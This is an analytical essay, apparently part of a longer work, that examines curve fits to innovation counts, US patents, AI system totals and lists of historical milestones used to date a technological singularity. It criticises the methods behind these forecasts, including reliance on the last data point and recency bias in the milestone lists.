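Long before t_m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is nearly the exponential E = Ke^(rK(t − t_m)). Dividing X by E gives

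X/E = 1/(1 + e^(rK(t − t_m))) = 1 − X/K.

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The curve is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection point. When it is 10% below, the inflection point is still 3.2 doubling times away, measured at the early growth rate.

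In practice even a gap of 10% is hard to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the early exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate removes most of the gap. If a series follows a logistic curve from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, an exponential drawn through its first and last points never differs from it by more than 2.6%. Von Foerster's population estimates typically differed from his curve by 7%, and counts of innovations are less reliable. If the series continues to 50% of its ceiling, the logistic curve rises up to 31% above an exponential through its end points, which good data can reveal.

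Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, used simulation to estimate the errors in logistic fits. They generated S-curves with random errors, fitted logistic curves to parts of them and recorded how far the results lay from the true values. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. The rule assumes that the growth is logistic. It is also hard to apply before growth has visibly slowed, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve.

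### Huebner's peak in 1873

The best-known projection of this kind is by Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he started with a published chronology of 8,583 important events in science and technology. He kept the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages and defined the rate of innovation as the number of events in each year divided by world population.

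Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, the rate of innovation per person would rise exponentially, because people would have ever more earlier inventions to build on. If it had a limit, the rate would follow a bell curve, peaking when technology was halfway to that limit. He found that the rate was highest in the nineteenth century and declined throughout the twentieth, despite better education and the invention of the computer.

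The curve he fitted is not logistic. It is a Gaussian, the bell curve of the normal distribution, modified to allow for a growing population:

R = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²).

R is the number of events per year per billion people, and P is world population in billions. A fit to the years from 1453 to 2003 gave k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. As population grows, the factor P^k₂ makes the bell higher and narrower. Like a logistic, the running total under such a curve is S-shaped, but it approaches its ceiling faster.

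The fitted rate peaked in 1873 at about 16 events per year per billion people. Huebner calculated that in 2024 it would fall below three, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. To get the ceiling, he multiplied the rate by population and added up the results for each year, including all future years. By this calculation, technology had reached 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. If 7,198 events are 85% of the total, about 1,300 events of similar importance remain.

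He meant an economic limit. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States, but it would never be worth the cost. He also suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence or genetic engineering could raise it. This weakens the projection considerably, because a limit that later inventions can raise does not determine how much technology is still to come.

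The rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873, but population kept growing quickly afterwards. Multiplying Huebner's formula by population shows that total innovations per year peaked only around 1980, at about 41. This later peak is the inflection point of the S-curve, so a reader who takes "singularity" to mean an inflection point would date Huebner's to about 1980, not 1873.

For comparison, Huebner fitted an exponential to the part of his S-curve before 1873. The table gives both curves as percentages of his limit.

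| Year | Huebner's S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 85% | 90% |
| 2018 | 90% | 100% |
| 2038 | 95% | 114% |

In 2004 the S-curve was only 6% below the exponential. A true logistic curve at 85% of its ceiling would lie 85% below its early exponential, but here population growth had offset most of the decline in the rate per person. The running total therefore gives little reason to prefer a curve with a limit. Huebner's case depends almost entirely on the falling rate per person, and therefore on his decision to divide by world population.

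### The dispute over the count

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected to that decision because people who produce innovations are a declining share of the world's population. More recent data support his premise. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used Wikipedia to compile innovations from throughout history and found them far more concentrated than population. For much of history, a single continent or a few countries produced over half of them.

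The choice of population can determine whether the rate of innovation per head rises or falls. World population grew 3.77-fold in the twentieth century. If the yearly number of innovations tripled over that period, the rate per head of world population would fall by 20%. But if population doubled in the countries where the innovators lived, the rate there would rise by 50%.

Huebner had anticipated this problem and used a second series, the number of US patents granted to US residents per head of population. It peaked in 1916 and declined afterwards, with an upswing in the 1990s. He thought it resembled a bell curve more than an exponential. According to Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, the rate fell by half between the peak and 1985 and was back at 75% of its peak in 1999. John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, found in newer figures that it had already recovered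 to 95%.

This series no longer fits the bell curve. The US patent office granted about 144,000 patents to US residents in 2018, or about 440 per million people, while the highest ten-year average on Huebner's chart was below 400. His answer to the objection about world population is therefore much weaker now.

Huebner considered population a lenient divisor. World output per person rose 9.62-fold in the twentieth century, so innovations divided by output per person fell 2.55 times as far as innovations divided by population. He argued that dividing by education spending would probably give a similar result, since in the United States it rose from 3.3% of output in 1949–50 to 7.7% in 2001–02. These comparisons suggest that innovation is becoming more expensive, not that it is approaching a limit. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) lists several later studies with similar findings: inventors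 are older when they make their first invention, the average inventor has fewer patents, and research productivity has declined in semiconductors, crops and health. But innovation can continue at the old pace if the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

The list of events caused as much disagreement as the denominator. Smart argued that much progress is hidden inside familiar products. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under their hoods is very different, and a chronology of major inventions may not record the change. Huebner suspected the opposite error, because many recent entries are only improvements. His chronology lists 37 events involving space-shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, about one in every 25 innovations that his curve gives for those years. Both objections are reasonable, but neither man measured how much his affected the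 result.

Smart's review contained another explanation, which stbalbach (2005) relayed to the forum MetaFilter in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. As people become richer and technology meets their material needs, they may care less about further technology and turn to improvements in entertainment, social life and status, which are harder to count. The count would then fall even if no technical or economic limit were near.

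According to Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021), the critics thought it practically impossible to measure such change objectively. That goes a little too far, since lists compiled for different purposes can agree. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Michael Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's rates and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Huebner's curve therefore probably isn't just a product of how one chronology was compiled. But Murray's inventory stops at 1950, so it can't confirm the decline after that date. Compilers may also share a bias against recent work, whose importance often takes decades to become clear.

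Counting patents avoids relying on a compiler's judgement, but the number of patents depends on patent law, which changed greatly over the period, and a trivial patent counts as much as the one for the telephone. Some studies therefore try to measure each patent's influence. According to the inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Funk and Owen-Smith examined 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005 and found that the average recent patent did less to displace earlier technology than those of the late 1970s. The number of patents can therefore rise while their average importance falls, which gives Huebner's argument some support.

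Another approach ranks patents by comparing the wording of each with that of earlier and later patents. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018) describes such a ranking for patents issued between 1840 and 2010. The resulting index of breakthroughs peaks in the 1880s, in the 1920s and 1930s, and again after 1980, when computers and communication drove the rise. Several waves fit this history better than a single bell curve that peaked a century ago.

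Nobody can check whether technology had reached 90% of its limit by 2018, because the limit is unknown. To test the curves, someone would have to count new events by the original chronology's standards. Huebner's S-curve implies about 30 events a year between 2004 and 2018, and his exponential about 55, a difference large enough to detect in principle. However, a compiler who listed twice as many events might have used looser standards, and Huebner warned against using his curve to predict exactly when the rate would reach a given level. Later official data can extend only the patent series in his evidence, and those data weaken his case.

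### A curve for physics

Counting innovations within one science avoids comparing very different kinds, such as space shuttles and medicines. In *Application of Logistic Analysis to the History of Physics*, David LePoire (2005) described the development of physics in logistic stages and found a centre in 1925. This date is plausible as a time of rapid change, since Werner Heisenberg published the first version of modern quantum mechanics that year.

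A logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so a midpoint in 1925 also determines how growth will slow. If physics had reached a tenth of its ceiling by 1700, it would reach nine tenths in 2150. This projection also depends on what counts as a stage. The discovery of a new field could add a stage and raise the ceiling, which a curve fitted to past stages cannot predict. Even if physics levels off, technology may not do so at the same time, since engineers can go on combining known principles in new ways.

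### US patents as a hyperbola

Combination is the basis of a model that leads to the opposite result. If inventors make new things by joining existing ones, each invention adds to the material for the next. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, let N be the total number of inventions. If any two can combine, the number of possible pairs grows roughly as N², so

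N′ = μN²,

which is hyperbolic growth. They tested the idea on US patents, using the running total instead of Huebner's yearly rate per person. For the years after 1980 the best fit was

N ∝ 1/(2027 − t)^0.87,

which corresponds to N′ growing as N^2.15 and becomes infinite in 2027.

The result depends heavily on the period fitted. Solé and colleagues found that patents grew about exponentially during the Industrial Revolution. From then until the late twentieth century, N′ grew only as the square root of N, so growth was slower than exponential and implied no singularity. For the latest period, the exponent is about 2 in their text but 1.5 in a figure caption. They acknowledged that choosing which part of the series to fit is far from simple. A fit that starts in 1980 begins close to the lowest point of Huebner's patent rate, so it includes the recovery but not the earlier decline.

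Later patent counts have fallen below the hyperbola. The US patent office issued patent number 8 million in August 2011. At the growth rate in the formula, the total would have reached about 13 million by June 2018 and 38 million by June 2024, but the office reached number 10 million and number 12 million in those months.

The theoretical part of the paper is more useful than the date, and Solé and colleagues themselves cared more about when singularities can arise than about fitting the data. They added two features to the model. An invention may combine k earlier ones instead of two, and old inventions may lose their usefulness. Suppose first that usefulness fades slowly, as a power of the number of inventions made since, with an exponent γ below 1. Then

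N′ ∝ N^(k(1−γ)),

and a singularity follows only if k(1 − γ) is greater than 1. With pairs of inventions and γ = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the total becomes infinite at a finite date. With γ = 0.6 it is 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential.

If usefulness instead fades exponentially, the equation for pairs becomes

N′ = m(1 − e^(−γN))²,

where m is a constant and γ now sets the rate of fading. While N is small, the right-hand side is close to mγ²N², and growth looks hyperbolic. Once N is large, it is close to m, a constant number of inventions per year. Inventors then draw on a roughly fixed stock of recent work, however many older inventions exist.

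This gives a third possible future besides an explosion and a ceiling, in which the total keeps growing forever along a straight line. The total number of US patents has grown this way since 2018, by a million about every three years. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of patents also depends on the law and on how many applications the patent office can process. But it does show that a slowdown is not enough to establish a ceiling, contrary to Huebner's assumption.

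*A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024) also fits a logistic curve to patents, using the worldwide total, and treats the deviations from it as part of a 56-year cycle. Forecasters have described patent data with a bell curve, a hyperbola, and a logistic curve with waves around it. They used different versions of the data, and each choice was defensible, but the choices led to incompatible forecasts.

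### AI systems in successive waves

A single S-curve cannot describe a technology that stalls and then takes off again. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, therefore added several logistic curves together to describe the history of artificial intelligence:

L = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

Each wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ and midpoint mᵢ, and wᵢ determines how long the wave lasts. L is the running total of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, in data from Our World in Data. A chess computer and a language model each count as one system, so the total does not measure how capable the systems are.

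| Wave | Ceiling, number of systems | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | mid-2024 |

Jin and colleagues concluded from the third wave that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the wave would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough occurred. The third curve would be at 92% to 97% of its ceiling in those years. They considered a technological singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

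The midpoint lies beyond the end of the data. In 2023 the third wave had reached only about 42% of its fitted ceiling, less than the half that Debecker and Modis's rule requires. Fits to parts of the same data show how uncertain the ceiling is. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. The ceilings of their latest waves add up to about 1,190, compared with 1,665 for the total, though systems from other kinds of organisation may explain some of the difference. All three midpoints fall between 2017 and 2022, so if the separate fits are right, the fastest growth was over before 2024.

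The comparison with other curves is even less decisive. The sum of logistic curves explained 99.96% of the variation in the total, and a power law with oscillations, the kind of curve that Johansen and Sornette fitted to world population, explained 99.95%. Their scores on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for extra constants, were also nearly equal, at 168.55 and 168.88. The sum of logistic curves had a much smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%. Although the two curves fit the totals almost equally well, the sum of logistic curves eventually levels off, while the power law leads to a singularity, with growth becoming infinitely fast at a finite date.

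Jin and colleagues also rejected exponential growth because a single exponential explained 94.5% of the variation, while a single logistic curve explained 98.5%. Most of that variation comes from the large totals of recent years. The exponential did better on average percentage error, which gives early and late years the same weight. Its error was 35%, compared with 50% for the logistic curve. The evidence against an exponential therefore depends partly on the measure of error used, as it did in the logistic fit to METR's time horizons.

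As a check, Jin and colleagues counted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023 and again found a midpoint in 2024. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both series end in the same year of rapid growth and are driven by the same enthusiasm for AI. The midpoints for separate fields range from 2018 for data structures and algorithms to 2026 for human–computer interaction. They also fitted logistic curves to the number of internet users and the number of transistors on graphics processors, and expected both to approach saturation after 2035. The number of internet users can't exceed the world's population, but no comparable fact sets a ceiling for the number of transistors or famous AI systems.

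Later events have hardly tested the fitted curve so far, because it falls only from about 96 new famous systems a year at its peak in 2024 to about 89 at the end of 2026. A slight change in what compilers consider famous could hide or produce such a drop. By 2030 the curve falls to about 65 a year, which would be easier to distinguish from continued growth.

If "development" means ability, METR's estimate of an acceleration since October 2025 is already evidence against a peak in 2024. Both findings could be true if developers released fewer famous systems but each new one improved more on its predecessor. In that case, the number of systems would be a poor guide to a singularity, which concerns what machines can do. The exception for a fundamental breakthrough also makes the projection hard to refute, because its supporters could attribute any continued growth to a fourth wave.

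## Fitting curves to lists of historical milestones

Some forecasters use only milestones, the events they judge to be major breaks in history, instead of counting both great and small inventions. The gaps between milestones have shrunk from billions of years to decades, and these forecasters fit a curve to the gaps and extend it to estimate a date for the singularity.

Theodore Modis, one of Huebner's critics, compiled a list of historical milestones to which several authors have fitted curves. One curve shows change peaking in the 1990s, and another shows it becoming infinite around 2021. A third shows it becoming infinite in 2029, which its author interprets as a slowdown.

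### Modis's 28 milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) merged thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources. The sources included Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list from Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. The sets contained 302 events, whose dates formed clusters. Modis treated each cluster as one milestone, which gave him 28, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

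Ten years later, Modis described the weaknesses of these data in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Only 12 of the 15 timelines he had used were independent. One had come without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates across the whole period, and most of the other sources dealt with the compiler's own field.

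Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all his milestones were about equally important, since each was among the greatest events known. If I is their common importance and ΔT the gap before the next milestone, the added complexity is

ΔC = I/ΔT.

The table shows the most recent milestones, with I set to 1.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Added complexity |
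|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2907 BC | 2,470 | 0.0004 |
| Democracy, city-states, Buddha | 437 BC | 997 | 0.0010 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 0.0011 |
| Renaissance, scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 | 0.0081 |
| Modern physics, radio, automobile | 1900 | 50 | 0.0200 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 0.0222 |
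| Internet, human genome | 1995 | unknown | unknown |

Complexity in this sense is only the reciprocal of the time between a milestone and the next one. By this measure, the milestone of 1950 added 42 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, because the next milestone followed after 45 years instead of 1.9 billion. That result comes from assuming that all milestones are equally important, and the data provide no test of that assumption.

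Modis then fitted two curves to the complexity values. One was an exponential. The other was the bell curve that describes the yearly growth of a logistic. He plotted both against the number of the milestone instead of its date, because recent milestones are too crowded in calendar time for either curve to fit. Each curve predicts the complexity of future milestones, which converts back into gaps and therefore dates. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, gives these forecasts:

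| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis's logistic curve reaches its midpoint at the 28th milestone, in the 1990s. Because the curve is symmetric, future gaps between milestones lengthen in the same way that past gaps shortened. Modis inferred from this that the universe will end in about 15 billion years.

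The exponential and logistic curves fit about equally well except at the last point. The exponential implies a gap of 29 years after the 1950 milestone, but the gap in Modis's dates is 45 years. This gap depends on how one dates a cluster of events, and his 1950 cluster includes both the Second World War and Sputnik, which flew in 1957. Modis originally preferred the logistic because of the quality of the fit and common sense. In 2012 he called the fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" and relied mainly on the exponential's failed forecasts.

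Modis also answered the objection that the Big Bang and the Internet do not belong on the same list. Leaving out the first two milestones hardly changes the curves, he wrote, and neither does leaving out everything before humans. This is because complexity values before the fall of Rome are close to zero on his scale. The early milestones therefore provide hardly any evidence for the curve's peak, whose position depends on about five gaps, the last of them 45 years long.

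### The argument from entropy

Modis later supported the bell curve with an argument from physics. Entropy, a measure of disorder, always increases in a closed system, while complexity first rises and then falls. When someone pours cream into coffee, the separate layers at the start and the uniform mixture at the end are easy to describe, while the swirls in between are harder. Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette calculated this rise and fall for a simulated cup of coffee. Modis proposed that complexity is the rate at which entropy grows. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity follows a bell curve that peaks at the S-curve's inflection point.

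The physics supports an eventual decline but doesn't show when it would begin. The coffee example gives no reason to place the peak in 1995 rather than a million years later. Earth receives energy from the Sun, so it is not a closed system, and Modis acknowledged that his milestones describe an open one. He noted that the Sun is near the middle of its life, but this fits a midpoint around now only on a scale of billions of years.

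Modis also cites Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas's *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* (2011) as evidence that complexity will decline. By his account, the paper examines profound changes in society over shorter periods, some driven by technology and others simply by people. He reports no dates from it, so it supports the direction of his forecast but not the milestone in 2033.

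### An exponential that ends on a date

An exponential normally has no finite-time singularity, yet Modis's exponential has one. Its horizontal axis is the reason. Each milestone adds 2.11 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is 2.11 times shorter. The forecast gaps after 1995 are 13.7 years, 6.5, 3.1, 1.5 and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to

13.7/(1 − 1/2.11) = 26 years,

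which puts the end in 2021. Modis described the same result in 2012. By 2022, he wrote, this curve would predict a milestone every six days, and change would become infinite within another year.

The general case shows what kind of curve this is. Suppose that every gap is q times shorter than the previous one, and let d be the time left until the end date when a milestone occurs. The gap after that milestone is then d(q − 1)/q. The rate of milestones, y, is one divided by the gap:

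y = [q/(q − 1)]/d.

This is a hyperbola in calendar time. With q = 2.11 and an end date of 2021, it becomes y = 1.9/(2021 − t).

Kurzweil presented Modis's data in several graphs in *The Singularity Is Near*, including one titled "Countdown to Singularity". He plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present and called the acceleration exponential, but it is not exponential in calendar time. An exponential has a constant doubling time. The rate of milestones in Modis's list doubled 27 times between the formation of the Milky Way and 1950, or once every 370 million years on average, but the later doublings took centuries or decades. Kurzweil used the graphs to illustrate acceleration and based his date of 2045 for the singularity on his projections of computing.

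Modis objected to this use of his data. He accused Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. He also argued that natural growth always follows an S-curve. Kurzweil accepted this but thought the levelling-off would come after the singularity. Kurzweil also argued that new S-curves replace old ones, and Modis replied that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too.

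Modis estimated that an exponential becomes clearly distinguishable from an S-curve at 13% of the ceiling, when only a sevenfold increase remains. In his examples, a process that had begun to affect society seriously had at most a 14-fold increase left, which he considered too little for a singularity. Like any logistic fit, this estimate helps only when growth has visibly begun to slow. An estimated ceiling can also be much too low. Modis expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, but by 2022 well over half of people there were online.

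### Korotayev's refit and Panov's list

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to Modis's list directly. He used the version in Kurzweil's book, which leaves out the Big Bang. For each milestone he divided one by the number of years to the next, a step he took from the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. He then searched for the end date that gave the best fit and obtained

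y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year. The best exponent for the denominator was 1.003, so he rounded it to 1. The curve had an R² of 0.999, meaning that it accounted for 99.9% of the variation.

Panov compiled his own list in Moscow at about the same time as Modis, and neither knew of the other's work. Its 20 entries, which Panov called biospheric revolutions, begin with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first cities and the information revolution of 1950. Korotayev fitted this list with y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, again with an R² of 0.999. He was astonished by the agreement with Modis's list and with the population hyperbola of 1960, which becomes infinite in 2026.

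Korotayev took these results as evidence of a simple law of evolution on Earth, but he did not expect an explosion around 2029. World population had followed a hyperbola until the early 1970s, when its growth slowed, decades before the hyperbola's singularity. He therefore interpreted the milestone curve's end date as a sign of an inflection point, after which evolution slows over the long term. He thought the slowdown had already begun, citing Huebner's innovation counts and several studies of slower economic growth.

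His comparison with population is a reasonable warning against extending the curve. However, his hyperbola has no inflection point, so his evidence for a slowdown comes from other data, which could support it without the list. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) made a similar objection, that limits such as scarce resources cause real slowdowns but the formulas don't include them. The date at which a formula becomes infinite is therefore practically no guide to when growth will slow.

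Korotayev also used calculations by Alexey Fomin to link the milestones to population. In human history, population grew about 2.8-fold from each of Panov's revolutions to the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. If the two factors are equal, the rate of revolutions is proportional to population. More people would then produce more breakthroughs, as in Kremer's model. The link covers only human history, so it cannot explain why dinosaurs and flowering plants should lie on the same curve.

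Bellina and colleagues proposed a more general mechanism, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Solé and colleagues had used the same mechanism to explain patents. If each milestone makes many more combinations possible, it multiplies the rate of further milestones by a constant factor, and the rate follows a hyperbola. Bellina and colleagues estimated this factor at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. However, they know of no specific process behind the milestones and assumed that any combination could matter. They also criticized equating the milestone pattern with population growth, because population itself followed a hyperbola, whereas the number of milestones grows only logarithmically as the time left before the singularity shrinks.

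They also showed that the singularity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. If the model advances in separate steps, the number of milestones grows explosively but stays finite at every step. Real milestones are separate events, so the continuous curve becomes less reliable near its end date.

### Even spacing on a logarithmic scale

The close fit has a simpler explanation than a law of evolution. Suppose that milestones occur 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before some end date. The gap after the first is 800 years, so the rate is 1/800, or 2/1600. The gap after the second is 400 years, and the rate is 2/800. Whenever each milestone is half as far from the end date as the previous one, the rate is exactly

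y = 2/d.

Such milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the end. Any list with this spacing, whatever the reason for it, produces Korotayev's hyperbola with a constant of 2, which is close to his values of 2.054 and 1.886.

The similarity of the two constants is also weak evidence. If gaps shrink by a factor of q, the constant is q/(q − 1), which changes little with q. It is 2 when q is 2 and 1.5 when q is 3. An exponent near 1 likewise follows from regular spacing on the logarithmic scale.

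An error of 50% barely affects the R² of 0.999, because the milestones' distances from 2029 range from 79 years to 10 billion, about eight orders of magnitude. For example, the formula implies a gap of 1.07 million years after the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, but the gap in Modis's list is 1.65 million years, or 54% longer. Across the whole list, the gaps take up from 34% to 75% of the time left until 2029.

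R² would still be above 0.99 for a much less regular list, in which each gap took up a random share, between a fifth and four fifths, of the time left before the end date. Most of the correlation arises because each gap is part of the time left, so long gaps can occur only when much time is left.

The choice of entries also affects the pattern. Modis's first milestone, "Big Bang and associated processes", includes the formation of the first atomic nuclei within minutes and of the first atoms after about 380,000 years. If a compiler listed these events separately, each early gap would be longer than the last, so an acceleration since the Big Bang appears only if one entry covers them all. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) treats the development of the universe after the Big Bang as a separate pattern that slowed down over billions of years.

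### How far the last gap moves the date

The ancient milestones make the curve look impressive but have little effect on its end date. Moving that date from 2029 to 2045 lengthens the time from the Renaissance to the end date by 3%, and the time from the 1950 milestone by 20%. The gaps between the most recent milestones therefore largely determine the end date.

A rough calculation shows how unstable such a date can be. If each gap between milestones is half the previous one, all future gaps add up to the last completed gap, so the projected end is the date of the last milestone plus the gap before it. The table applies this rule to Modis's list as if it had stopped at earlier milestones.

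| Last milestone on the list | Gap before it, years | Projected end |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, 437 BC | 2,470 | 2033 |
| Fall of Rome, 560 | 997 | 1557 |
| Renaissance, 1461 | 901 | 2362 |
| Industrial Revolution, 1777 | 316 | 2093 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 123 | 2023 |
| DNA and nuclear energy, 1950 | 50 | 2000 |
| Internet, 1995 | 45 | 2040 |

A fit to the complete list would vary less from row to row because it averages over several gaps. But adding one milestone, or changing the date of the last one, could still move the projected end by decades.

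The forecast depends heavily on when the data end. Bellina and colleagues illustrated this with the examples of Charlemagne and Napoleon from the 1960 population paper. They mistook the paper's errors in the predicted date for distances into the future, but the examples still support the point. They considered a reliable estimate of the date almost impossible.

Panov calculated a singularity in 2004 from his own list, 23 years before the date of 2027 that Korotayev calculated from nearly the same list. Panov assumed that the gaps between events shrink by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and he included the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 as the last event. Korotayev used that event only to measure the gap after 1950. Since the two methods gave such different dates, it looks largely accidental that the dates from Modis's list and Panov's were only two years apart. Korotayev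 himself warned against taking their closeness too seriously.

### Recency bias

People know more about recent events than about distant ones and tend to consider the recent ones more important. Modis himself wrote in 2012 that the fading of events from collective memory could by itself explain the exponential pattern. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. Modis asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

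The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a specific form of this bias in 2006. People may devote about the same amount of memory to the last few decades, the last few centuries and the last few millennia. A list that reflects this habit has roughly the same number of entries for each tenfold step back in time. Its entries are therefore evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which is enough to produce a hyperbola.

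Korotayev's main defence is that Modis and Panov worked independently. Their original lists share no sources, and 18 of Panov's 30 references were works by Russian scientists. The lists also differ greatly. Only the origin of life has about the same name and date in both, and they have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev was impressed that such different lists follow the same curve.

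The difference between the events Modis and Panov chose is at least as good an argument for bias as for a real pattern. If history had a fixed series of major breaks, independent compilers should find many of the same ones. Modis and Panov chose different events but spaced them similarly, as one would expect if they shared a habit of dividing the past. Using independent sources does not remove that habit, because geologists, archaeologists and historians in every country also divide recent time more finely.

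There is still evidence of acceleration. Life consisted of single cells for most of its history, and records of population and output show that change became much faster after 1700. But recency bias makes the exact curve unreliable, and the projected date of the singularity depends on that curve.

### Adams, Hawkins and the author's own time

Authors derived dates from shrinking periods long before Modis. Korotayev traces the earliest such calculation based on human history to the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* in 1909. Adams proposed that the length of each phase of thought, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous phase. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900. The electrical phase would then last about 17 years and the next phase about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase continued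 until 2000, the limit would come in about 2025.

The rule is mathematically flawed because its results depend on the unit of time. A 300-year phase is followed by one of about 17 years if the square root is taken in years, but by one of only five years if it is taken in months, since 300 years is 3,600 months and the square root of 3,600 is 60. Repeated square roots also approach one rather than zero, so in years the rule leads to an endless series of phases that each last about a year, and Adams got a final date only because he stopped applying it.

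In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins described a series of "mindsteps", irreversible changes in how people understand the cosmos. He projected the next ones for 2021, 2045 and 2051, with the series ending in 2053. Each interval is about a quarter of the previous one, so the series is another hyperbola in calendar time.

If recency bias produces these dates, they should move with the time of writing. Adams's first date was 12 years after he wrote, and Modis's exponential of 2002 ended 19 years ahead. Panov's date of 2004 was practically the present. Sergey Grinchenko's 2001 calculation, which Korotayev also reports, put the singularity in the recent past, in 1981, and Grinchenko regarded the time since then as a slowdown. Hawkins's date, 70 years ahead, fits less well. The pattern suggests recency bias, but a handful of dates calculated by different rules cannot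 establish it. Most of these authors also wrote so recently that a real singularity in this century would be close to their own time.

### AI as a milestone

Modis's strongest evidence against the exponential was that the milestones it predicted had not appeared. In a later update of his 2002 article, he pointed out that they had been due in 2008, 2015 and 2018. By 2024 he counted five missing. He wrote that there had been many small advances, but nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

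Korotayev's hyperbola has a similar problem. Its formula implies that the Internet in 1995 would be followed by milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027. It would be hard to name an advance as important as the Industrial Revolution for each of these dates. This counts against the hyperbola as a forecast, but not against Korotayev's view that evolution had already stopped following the curve.

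The claim that nothing comparable has happened since the 1990s is much harder to defend in 2026. METR's time horizons alone grew from minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. Modis had argued that people recognise a real milestone early, as they did when the Internet was spreading. AI meets that standard, and he has since changed his position. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and treats AI as the latest, about equal in importance to the Internet.

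How well AI fits the original curves depends on the date one gives it:

- If the milestone is the breakthrough of deep neural networks in image recognition in 2012, it agrees almost exactly with Korotayev's hyperbola and comes three years after the exponential's date.
- If it is the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it is 13 years late for the exponential and 11 years early for the logistic.
- If AI is only part of a wider cluster with robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, as Modis had suggested for 2033, the logistic can still be right.

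If the latest milestone is dated to 2022, the last three gaps are 50, 45 and 27 years. The Internet would then have added 0.037 units of complexity, compared with about 0.026 on the logistic curve and 0.073 on the exponential. This is between the two forecasts, but it means complexity was still rising after Modis's projected peak.

Modis's new bell curve puts the next milestone of comparable importance around 2050 to 2052. On the old curve, the milestone after the one in 2033 was due in 2078, so one additional entry has helped bring that forecast forward by more than 25 years. The peak has moved too. In 2002 Modis concluded that the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate, but Modis (2026) writes that the rapid rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing".

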